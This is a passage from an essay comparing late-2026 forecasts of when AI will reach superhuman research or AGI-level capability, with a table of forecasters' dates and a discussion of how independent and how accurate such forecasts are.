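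Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts again in response to METR's report. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try, gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding, gives February 2027.

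| Forecaster | Date | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon on METR-style software tasks at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (median) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
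| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Cotra writes in her November essay that the evidence points to superintelligence within a year, but she calls this a naive extrapolation of compounding progress. That is different from saying that she expects it, though her essay is sometimes counted among the shortest forecasts.

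An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also be a 1-day AGI, so anyone who gives such an AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must give 1-day AGI at least the same chance. The forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher don't imply the same about 1-day AGI, because a system could take over AI research while still being worse than office workers at reading receipts or than nurses at noticing what is wrong with a patient.

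The methods behind the 2027 dates are also not fully independent, because most of them use data from Anthropic. The AI Futures Project names METR's report, which includes redacted evidence, as its biggest reason for changing its mind. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, many of the estimates would move later together.

Some past forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred, and others predicted slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of other people's forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Alpöge and Claude solved one eleven months after the deadline. In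 *hurtling through 2026*, Cotra writes that by early March her forecast for software horizons already seemed clearly too conservative.

For software tasks with a clear test of success, current systems are already at or near one hour, and an 80% horizon of a full day is probably months away at most. For computer-based research and office work, reliable hour-long performance seems most likely in 2027 or early 2028, and day-long performance between late 2027 and 2030. These ranges would be too late if METR is right about Anthropic and other companies follow, and too early if the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon is real. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report.
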